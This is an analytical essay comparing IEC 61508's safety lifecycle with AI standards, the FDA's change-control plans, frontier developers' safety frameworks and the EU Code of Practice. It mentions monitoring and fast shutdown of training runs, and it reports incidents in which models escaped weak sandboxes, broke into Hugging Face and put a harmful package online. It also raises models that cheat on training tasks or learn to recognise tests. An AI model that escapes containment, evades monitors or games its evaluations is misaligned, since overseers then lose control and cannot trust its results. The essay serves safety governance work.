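One of the early objections to programmable controllers, Lundteigen recalls, was that software is easier to change than relay wiring, so updates might introduce new faults by accident. The modification phase, phase 15, deals with this problem. In the 1997 text it works as follows:

1. Someone issues an authorised request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect.
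2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. This includes enough hazard analysis to decide how widely and deeply to repeat the later phases. It also covers other changes under way at the same time.
3. The company decides whether to go ahead, based on the analysis.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the company returns to an appropriate earlier phase and carries out all the phases after it.
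5. The company records the change, the analysis, and the repeated verification and validation.

The 2010 edition keeps the phase, and its diagram has an arrow back to the appropriate earlier phase.

Lundteigen describes the aim as finding any reason not to make the change. Even a new setpoint, the value at which a safety function acts, may require engineers to revise the hazard analysis. On the heated vessel, a technician could raise the cut-off from 8 to 8.5 bar in seconds. But the heating element stays hot after the power goes off, so the pressure would keep rising from 8.5 bar instead of 8, and the relief valve would have to release more pressure.

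Some evidence supports giving changes this attention. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering cites a report by the UK's Health and Safety Executive that attributed 44% of control-system failures to inadequate specifications, 20% to changes after commissioning, and 15% to poor operation and maintenance. These figures suggest that passing the first assessment isn't enough, but they don't measure how risky a typical change is, because they don't include the number of harmless changes.

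In ISO/IEC 5338, the nearest equivalent is the maintenance process, which can include any activity from the earlier processes. The standard lists four influences on when to update a model: changes in how the organisation works, changes in the data, falling accuracy and the time since the last update. It gives less guidance on what to check after an update, and has no rule for choosing which earlier work to repeat.

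An annex describes use cases in which teams retrained a model, evaluated it and put it back into use. In one case, the new model first had to beat the old one in an A/B test, which compares two versions under similar conditions, and then reach a required accuracy. Both are sensible checks of performance, but a new model can be better on average and still be worse in a rare, dangerous situation. The old model may also not have been safe enough.

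### A new post-training run

Suppose a developer released a model three months ago and now wants it to work longer on programming tasks without help. The developer takes the released weights and adds two weeks of reinforcement learning. The classifiers and usage policy stay the same.

Lundteigen holds that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't permit AI at all, so the developer would be using its method without claiming conformity. The table shows how the update would proceed under each document.

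| Step | IEC 61508, modification phase | ISO/IEC 5338, maintenance process |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the work | An authorised request names the hazards that longer programming work could affect | The team decides that the model needs an update |
| Before training | Impact analysis, including hazard analysis | New tasks and data, prepared as necessary |
| Where work resumes | At the earliest phase that the change affects, followed by every later phase | Usually at implementation, where training takes place |
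| Testing | Repeated verification and validation, after checking that the old test procedures still apply | Verification, with new test data if necessary |
| If the result is bad | Further analysis, and a return to an earlier phase | More training, or rollback to the previous model |

If the run only made the model lay out its code more neatly, the developer could probably return to phase 10, realisation. But a model that can work longer on a program may also be able to work longer on a cyberattack. This changes the risk of a hazardous event, so the developer should go back to phase 3, the hazard analysis. It would then reconsider the safety requirements and how much each safeguard must contribute, before planning the new tests.

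The developer can't complete this analysis before training, because nobody knows how much the model's hacking skills will improve. The developer would need one impact analysis before the run, based on a forecast, and another afterward, based on test results. The oscillating valve is a precedent for the second analysis.

A team following ISO/IEC 5338 could do all of this. The standard's risk management continues throughout the lifecycle, so a careful team would probably think about cyberattacks. But the maintenance process doesn't require anyone to do so before the update goes ahead.

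Deciding which old results are still valid is harder. For ordinary software, engineers rely on traceability records, which connect each requirement to its code and tests. If a programmer corrects the vessel's pressure display, the records can show that the cut-off doesn't use that code. Most of the evidence for the cut-off is then still valid, and a regression test can check for unintended effects.

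A neural network has no comparable boundaries between its functions. Training on programming can alter weights that also affect answers about medicine, and in the experiments on emergent misalignment, narrow training changed behaviour on unrelated subjects. The developer should therefore assume that the new training run has invalidated every earlier result about the model's behaviour, though it can often keep evidence that does not concern behaviour.

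| Earlier evidence | Valid after the new run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what the developer filtered out of the pretraining data | Yes, after checking the new tasks | New training material could restore the missing knowledge |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | No | The run may have strengthened them |
| Tests of refusals | No | Training on another subject can weaken them |
| Attacks on the classifiers | Partly | The classifiers are the same, but they now screen a different model's answers |
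| Tests of how quickly staff close abusive accounts | Mostly | The procedure doesn't depend on the weights |
| Share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders | Yes | The suppliers have changed nothing |
| A hospital's test of its letter-sorting tool | No | The new model may miss different urgent letters |

This is a practical reason to put safety functions outside the model where possible. Most of the evidence for an account limit stays valid through ten model updates, whereas the developer must retest refusals after each one.

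### Agile development under IEC 61508

Software companies have faced a milder version of this problem for years. Many use Scrum, in which a team works in "sprints" of a few weeks and shows the customer a working part of the product after each one. The remaining work is on a list called the backlog, which the customer can reorder between sprints.

SafeScrum adapts this method to IEC 61508 for functions up to SIL 3. Its developers describe it in a paper on changes to certified products (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*). Before the sprints begin, the team completes phases 1 to 4 in the usual way, from concept to overall safety requirements, and puts the results into the backlog.

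Whenever the team takes an item from the backlog, it checks whether the change would affect the system's level of safety. It logs the answer, and the log becomes part of the report for the assessor. If the change would affect safety, the team needs a strategy, which may add new items to the backlog. The team may need to analyze the item again when it works out the details, or if the customer rejects the result.

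SafeScrum is therefore a loop inside a sequence. It works because, as Myklebust and colleagues observed, safety requirements stay fairly stable while other requirements change considerably. The pressure in the vessel has to stay below 10 bar however often the company redesigns the display. A frontier developer can't rely on this stability, because a model's new skill can create a hazard that requires a new safety requirement.

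Ordinary companies also find impact analysis difficult. IEC 61508 requires it but doesn't explain how to do it, which Myklebust and colleagues say leaves newcomers "totally in the dark". They report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months or years, and that some products never got approval.

The evidence that SafeScrum improves safety is thin. *An Exploratory Study of Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) found few empirical studies of agile methods in this field, and most of the research was still theoretical. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) noted that SafeScrum includes repeated safety audits but no guidance on dividing safety work between teams.

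That omission would matter to a frontier developer. Suppose one team trains the model to work for longer without help, while another loosens a classifier because customers complain about refusals. Each team might reasonably conclude that its own change is small, but together the changes could let an attacker run a long, mostly unsupervised operation. IEC 61508's rule about considering other current changes covers this case, but someone has to know about both changes to apply it.

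### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way to reduce repeated assessments. A company applying to sell an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts: the planned changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) described the version issued on 4 December 2024 as final, and the National Law Review reported another final version on 18 August 2025.

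For example, a company might sell a model that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, as long as each new version misses no more bleeds than the original on a fixed set of test scans. A version that also looked for tumours would be outside the plan.

In IEC 61508 terms, the company does one impact analysis for a whole family of changes. It also sets the pass mark before anyone has a finished model to defend.

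A frontier developer could write a useful plan for small updates, such as training a classifier on newly discovered jailbreaks. The programming run would be much harder to include, because the developer still needs to find out how it affects the model's hacking skills. The plan could instead allow any further training that keeps the model below fixed scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Such a limit is only as good as the tests behind it. A training run could leave every score unchanged but teach the model to recognise the tests, or cause misbehaviour on subjects they don't cover. The FDA also reviews a device with a stated medical use, which gives the company a manageable list of things to test, and the company can't authorise its own plan. A frontier developer that wrote, approved and revised its plan without outside review would get the convenience of this arrangement but little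 of its assurance.

### When assessment takes longer than the release interval

In 2026, leading developers have often replaced a model within two or three months, and a thorough safety analysis can take longer. The STPA trial at Google took two engineers five months of part-time work. The attacks on Anthropic's newer classifiers took 1,700 hours, equivalent to just over four weeks for ten people full time, but tested only one layer of protection.

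Under IEC 61508, an impact analysis determines how much work to repeat after a change, so not every change requires a complete reassessment. Suppose a developer releases five versions a year, a full analysis takes 21 weeks, and an impact analysis with a fixed set of tests takes two. Five full analyses would take 105 weeks, so at least three teams would have to work in parallel. One full analysis and four shorter ones would take 29 weeks.

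The shorter analyses can miss a gradual change. Suppose each new version succeeds at 15% more hacking tasks than the one before, and the developer requires a full analysis only after a rise of 20%. After five updates, the model succeeds at twice as many tasks, but no single update has triggered a full analysis. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full analysis, as well as with its immediate predecessor. The A/B test in the ISO/IEC 5338 use case can also miss gradual changes.

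Some changes should lead to a full analysis whatever the scores are, such as pretraining a new model or giving an existing one new tools or wider access to the developer's own computers.

Even with these savings, the work may take more than two months. But the release interval is a commercial choice, and the safety method shouldn't have to fit it. If the impact analysis shows that a change needs four months of work, the developer should release the new version later or make a smaller change.

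### Safety cases that change with the model

A safety case could make these repeated decisions easier, because it sets out the argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* described rudimentary safety cases as already feasible, but its subjects for further research included when and how developers should update them after deployment.

A developer could give every piece of evidence an expiry condition. The result of a hacking test would expire whenever the model's weights change. Evidence that a sandbox has no internet connection would expire after any change to the network, and a program could also repeat the check every hour. Staff could then see which parts of the argument no longer have valid support.

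OpenAI's safety case for its training runs contained a mistaken assumption about internet access. A regular automatic check might have found the opening earlier, but only if it had tried the same route as the agent.

Automatic updates are less useful when the argument is incomplete. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the safety case contains no claim about it, and no evidence will expire to trigger an update when the hazard appears. People still have to repeat the hazard analysis. An independent assessor should also review the argument periodically, and IEC 61508 has a workable method for this. The assessor considers the work done since the last assessment and how far the company has followed the previous recommendations.

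The developer also has to decide what happens to a model in use when part of its safety case expires. Rollback, which ISO/IEC 5338 recommends mainly for poor performance, would be a good default because it returns customers to an earlier version whose safety evidence is still valid. The developer has to keep that version ready to run and update its safety case as attackers find new jailbreaks. The developer cannot roll back a new version after publishing its weights.

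## What lifecycle do frontier safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice imply?

Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published rules for when to test a model and whether to continue with it. They link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, covers many of the same topics. Rules about when to test put the work in some order, so the frameworks and the Code imply a lifecycle, although neither the companies nor the EU set out to write one.

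### What triggers an assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reported that developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now differ more in what prompts an assessment.

OpenAI mainly uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *Preparedness Framework* covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance.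 A significant change to a released model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can require a new evaluation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. Throughout a model's life, the company tries to detect whether it has reached one, and uses early-warning evaluations to tell when it is getting close. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, alongside its older "critical" ones. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some safety and security measures during ordinary development, before a model reaches any critical level.

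Anthropic relies more on scheduled reporting. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones. A new release doesn't need its own Risk Report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly.

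The 30-day deadline is for publishing, and Anthropic may well do the analysis earlier. But the policy lets the company use a model internally for a month before outsiders see any account of its risks, whereas IEC 61508 requires an assessment before the hazards are present.

Anthropic used to tie its assessments more closely to training. Under version 2.0 of its safety framework, from October 2024, it reassessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. A compute trigger can make a developer stop and test during a training run, whereas a report due every few months might come long before or after the run that produces a dangerous skill.

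### What decision follows

At OpenAI, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

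Google DeepMind can't broadly deploy a model until an internal governance body has approved a safety case, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, ConductAtlas' summary of the policy. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google also applies safety case reviews to large-scale internal use.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

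The policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two narrow cases. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The second case is when all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) adds that it is free to pause in other circumstances, but a customer can't rely on an optional pause.

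| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly riskier model | High or Critical capability, or a significant change to a model | A model reaches or approaches a capability level |
| Point in development | Internal or public deployment | Before release; also during development for Critical models | Throughout the model's life, especially before broad deployment |
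| Decision | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Do the safeguards reduce the risk enough? | Is the safety case good enough? |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Leadership, advised by a safety group | An internal governance body |
| Afterwards | Report changes in safeguards and review past decisions | Reassess safeguards and monitor use | Keep checking for new capability levels |

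All these decision-makers belong to the company or its governing bodies. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google's framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. IEC 61508 would require a separate organisation to assess the most demanding safety functions, whatever the company published.

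### The training pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on evaluations from the previous few days (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

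The Preparedness Framework worked well here, because OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary. It had worked less well in July. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the framework's special duties during development didn't apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face. The danger in July came from the models' skills combined with impossible tasks, disabled safeguards and a weak sandbox, which a threshold based on skills alone could not capture.

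OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped after the break-in:

- It paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments.
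- It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before July, it mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, but not every run that used tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

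The monitoring system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The response could therefore take an hour, about as long as Claude Mythos 5's harmful package was online.

The breach on 20 September tested these arrangements. The alert worked, but staff were slow to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the shared computing infrastructure, so research teams don't have to build their own. It makes the shutdown faster but doesn't speed up the decision to shut down, because the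 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system gives the command.

By August, OpenAI had decided that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. It is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Safety documents before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls a full safety case an aspiration rather than an immediate requirement, because the behaviour of each new generation of models is hard to predict.

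Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal. Managers responsible for the run would also be responsible for the safety case and incident response, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

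The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports further technical guidelines. Developers should check the training tasks for ways to cheat. They should measure evaluation awareness and set limits in advance, above which the run can't continue. They should also let checkpoints from the run attack the sandbox, subject to a safety analysis, and store tamper-proof records of what agents did.

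These proposals would add a stopping point within the build stage, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or either kind of deployment. They also apply to the decision to continue a run, when it is too late to filter the pretraining data easily.

### The stages that developers already use

OpenAI's three stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment are probably the closest any developer has come to a published lifecycle for safety decisions. Combined with the other frameworks and OpenAI's September proposal, they suggest this sequence:

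1. **Choose the threats.** The developer selects a few severe harms and defines the capabilities that would make them more likely.
2. **Pretrain and measure.** It looks for those capabilities in early versions of the model.
3. **Post-train under containment.** It keeps the model in a sandbox, monitors its use of tools and reviews the safety documents before continuing.
4. **Deploy internally.** Staff use the model for real work after a safety review.
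5. **Decide on release.** The company assesses the model's capabilities and safeguards, and someone with authority approves or rejects it.
6. **Deploy externally.** The company releases the model, sometimes to selected customers first.
7. **Monitor and reassess.** It watches for misuse, publishes reports and repeats the assessment after important changes.

No company follows this list exactly. Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover several models at different points in the list, and a developer can return to stage 3 with a model that is already in stage 7.

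When a model moves from training to internal use, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring for safety. OpenAI keeps models in training away from the live internet, but staff can give a model in internal use access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and internal infrastructure.

### What the EU Code asks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models on the EU market. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

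The chapter describes a fuller process than most company frameworks:

- **Framework.** The developer writes down its process for managing risk, including the trigger points for testing and the criteria for accepting risk. It must finish this within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model qualifies, and at least two weeks before release.
- **Identification.** It considers four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others and describe scenarios for each risk it identifies.
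- **Analysis.** It combines model evaluations with outside information, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity.
- **Acceptance.** It compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable.
- **Mitigation.** If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or restricts access, and then repeats the assessment. It must also protect the weights from theft.
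- **Model Report.** It explains its decision to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model.

The developer must complete this full process before release. During the rest of the model's life, including training, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points chosen in advance. It could base these points on time, training compute, stages of development, wider access or new tools. For example, it could test after pretraining, halfway through reinforcement learning and before internal deployment, or choose far fewer points as long as it justified them.

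Acceptance is the step closest to IEC 61508's concept of tolerable risk, but each developer writes its own criteria. The Code requires measurable risk tiers for each named risk, normally defined by model capabilities. A tier might specify that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack without limiting how often such attacks succeed in the real world. Two developers could therefore have models in the same tier and accept very different amounts of risk.

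The Code is stronger on changes. A developer must update the Model Report if it has reason to believe its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. More post-training, new tools, new uses or a serious incident could each be a reason. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a slightly weaker commitment from OpenAI, to reassess at least every six months whether an update is needed.

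The Code's rule on deliberate changes is fairly close to phase 15 of IEC 61508. But under the Code, a developer could finish a new training run before assessing its effects, whereas IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis first.

Under the Code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must make an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Because this duty covers the whole lifecycle, it can apply before release. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its models, so if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 25 July.

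### When a model's life begins and who becomes its provider

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes anything the same provider later does to that model, before or after release. The lifecycle standards leave these boundaries open.

This suits the way developers build several versions from one pretrained model. DeepSeek's V3.2 started from a checkpoint of the previous version, so it would probably share that version's lifecycle. A provider couldn't avoid its duties by giving the model a new name after every post-training run.

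The starting point is less suitable for safety work. The Code lists filtering the training data as an example of a safety mitigation, but a developer has to do most of it before the lifecycle officially begins. The same is true of deciding which threats matter and which knowledge to leave out. Under the guidelines, though, a provider should estimate the model's training compute before the large run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations, the AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification could be a useful early checkpoint, although it depends on the size of the run rather than its hazards.

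The guidelines' rough criterion is that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

Very few customers will come near that limit. The hospital's software supplier wouldn't, even if its fine-tuning accidentally removed most of the model's refusals, which Qi and colleagues showed can happen with very little training. The rule protects small companies from duties they couldn't carry out, but it depends on how much training a change takes rather than how the change affects safety. As a result, there may be nobody with a clear duty to repeat the model's safety assessment after a dangerous modification that takes little training.

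### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

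These powers give the Code's stages more weight than those in any voluntary standard. The AI Office can ask why a developer considered a risk acceptable and compare the answer with what happened later. But the developer still decides alone whether to release the model, because release doesn't require the Office's approval.

OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company meets the EU Code and a California law, while a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, remains the basis for the company's own decisions. A developer's staff may so have to follow two sets of triggers for the same model.

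### Mapping the frameworks onto IEC 61508

In the table, "partly" means developers do some of the work but don't produce an important output of the IEC 61508 phase. "Empty" means the frameworks have no clear equivalent. The company column combines the strongest elements of all three frameworks and OpenAI's recent practice, so no single company necessarily covers all of it.

| IEC 61508 phase | Company frameworks | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
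|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Partly: threat models, but no defined use or environment | Partly: risk scenarios and expected uses |
| 2. Overall scope definition | Present: chosen areas of severe harm | Present: four named risks and a search for others |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | Partly: evaluations of selected threats | Present: identification, modelling and estimation |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | Partly: capability thresholds and required safeguards | Partly: acceptance criteria and risk tiers |
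| 5. Safety requirements allocation | Empty | Empty |
| 6. Operation and maintenance planning | Partly: monitoring and response | Partly: monitoring after release |
| 7. Safety validation planning | Partly: planned evaluations | Partly: trigger points and evaluation methods |
| 8. Installation and commissioning planning | Empty | Empty |
| 9. Electronic system safety requirements | Partly: security levels and standards for safeguards | Partly: a stated security goal |
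| 10. Realisation | Partly: containment and monitoring during training | Partly: tests and safeguards during development |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | Partly: policy proposals for detecting and responding to threats | Partly: tools that help others reduce the risk |
| 12. Installation and commissioning | Present: internal, then external deployment | Partly: release, with staged access as an option |
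| 13. Safety validation | Partly: safety case, safeguards review or Risk Report | Partly: full assessment and Model Report |
| 14. Operation, maintenance and repair | Present: monitoring and incident response | Present: monitoring and incident reporting |
| 15. Modification and retrofit | Partly: reassessment after major changes | Present: update before releasing a material change |
| 16. Decommissioning or disposal | Empty | Partly: withdrawal, and security until the weights are deleted |

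The lack of an equivalent to phase 5, safety requirements allocation, is easy to overlook because the Code has a commitment called "systemic risk responsibility allocation". That commitment requires developers to assign people to manage and oversee risks, but it doesn't specify how much of the total risk reduction should come from refusals, classifiers or outside screening. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss how effective its safeguards are, which is a good start, but it doesn't require a share of the risk reduction to be set for each safeguard.

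Omitting Phase 8, installation and commissioning planning, matters when something goes wrong during setup. Anthropic's evaluation machines had an internet connection because two companies misunderstood each other. A commissioning plan would have specified who must check the connection, and how, before the first test. OpenAI's security requirements now include much of what such a plan would contain for its research environments, but the frameworks don't make the plan a separate output.

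The company frameworks don't cover retirement, even though a retired model can still affect other models. A developer might switch off a model after discovering that it cheats, but keep using a second model trained on its answers. OpenAI's September guidelines come close to addressing this by proposing that it be easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring another model's attempts, so that the developer can undo the effects if necessary.

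In the phases marked "partly", developers analyse hazards, write requirements and validate the result, but they mostly start from a list of severe threats. The frameworks therefore offer little help with the hospital's delayed letters.

### Moving risk work ahead of training

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues propose doing much more of this work before the final training run. They combine methods from aviation, nuclear power and other established industries with existing AI practice. Their framework has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

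Identification includes literature reviews and risk models, which set out the steps from a model's capability to real harm. It also includes open-ended red-teaming, in which people look for new dangers instead of testing only for known ones. Red-teaming addresses the main weakness of threat scenarios, but it requires a model, so some identification has to wait until after training begins.

The developer then sets a risk tolerance and translates it into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators measure the danger, for example by how many hacking tasks the model can complete. Key control indicators measure the safeguards, for example by how often a classifier stops an attack. The developer decides in advance which control level each risk level requires.

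Suppose a developer decides that if its model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, its classifier must stop 95% of prepared attacks, and that if the model completes 60%, the classifier must stop 99.5%. These figures are invented. Real ones would have to come from a risk model, because otherwise they would be guesses. If the developer writes down its figures before training, it can start building the stronger classifier early.

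Campos and colleagues argue that starting risk management early reduces the burden, because a developer doesn't have to do all of it between the end of training and the planned release. This is persuasive because most of the work on tolerances, threat models and control targets needs no finished model, and a developer can reuse the same analysis for several training runs.

The measurements are harder to do earlier. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large a safety margin it needed between a current model and a dangerous threshold. Requirements based on a poor forecast may leave out the skill that turns out to matter. OpenAI's pause in August suggests a workable compromise. Before its largest run, OpenAI trained and evaluated at a smaller scale to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Smaller runs can't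 reveal everything a larger one will produce, but the developer can use them to correct its forecast while changes are still easy to make.

### Why developers want flexibility

Some of the developers' reasons for avoiding fixed rules come from experience. Anthropic's early policy required evaluations every three months. In the policy's first year, the company completed one round three days late and used the delay to improve the tests. It concluded that the short interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also found that detailed testing methods could become outdated as research advanced.

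By 2026 Anthropic had extended this reasoning to safeguards. It considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid, and prefers to ask whether the developer can argue strongly that the risk is low. Safety engineers might find this approach familiar because IEC 61508 is also flexible about the lifecycle, though under that standard an independent assessor judges the result.

Anthropic's other main reason is competition. It argues that the world could become more dangerous if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind also says that its security measures have their full benefit only if other developers adopt them broadly.

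Competition could justify a different release decision, but not a less complete hazard analysis. A developer can finish the analysis, conclude that the risk is high, and still argue that stopping unilaterally would make matters worse. Anthropic's policy requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks in such cases. This is valuable because comparing a dangerous model only with competitors' models could make it look safe.

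Outside commentators disagree about the trade-off. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

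The thresholds have also changed as models approached them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, then revised the new version of that threshold in April and July. Its published reasons for each change are plausible, because nobody had previously needed to measure when AI research becomes automated. But an engineer who changed a vessel's pressure limit three times in five months, while the pressure was rising, would have to convince an independent assessor that the vessel was still safe.
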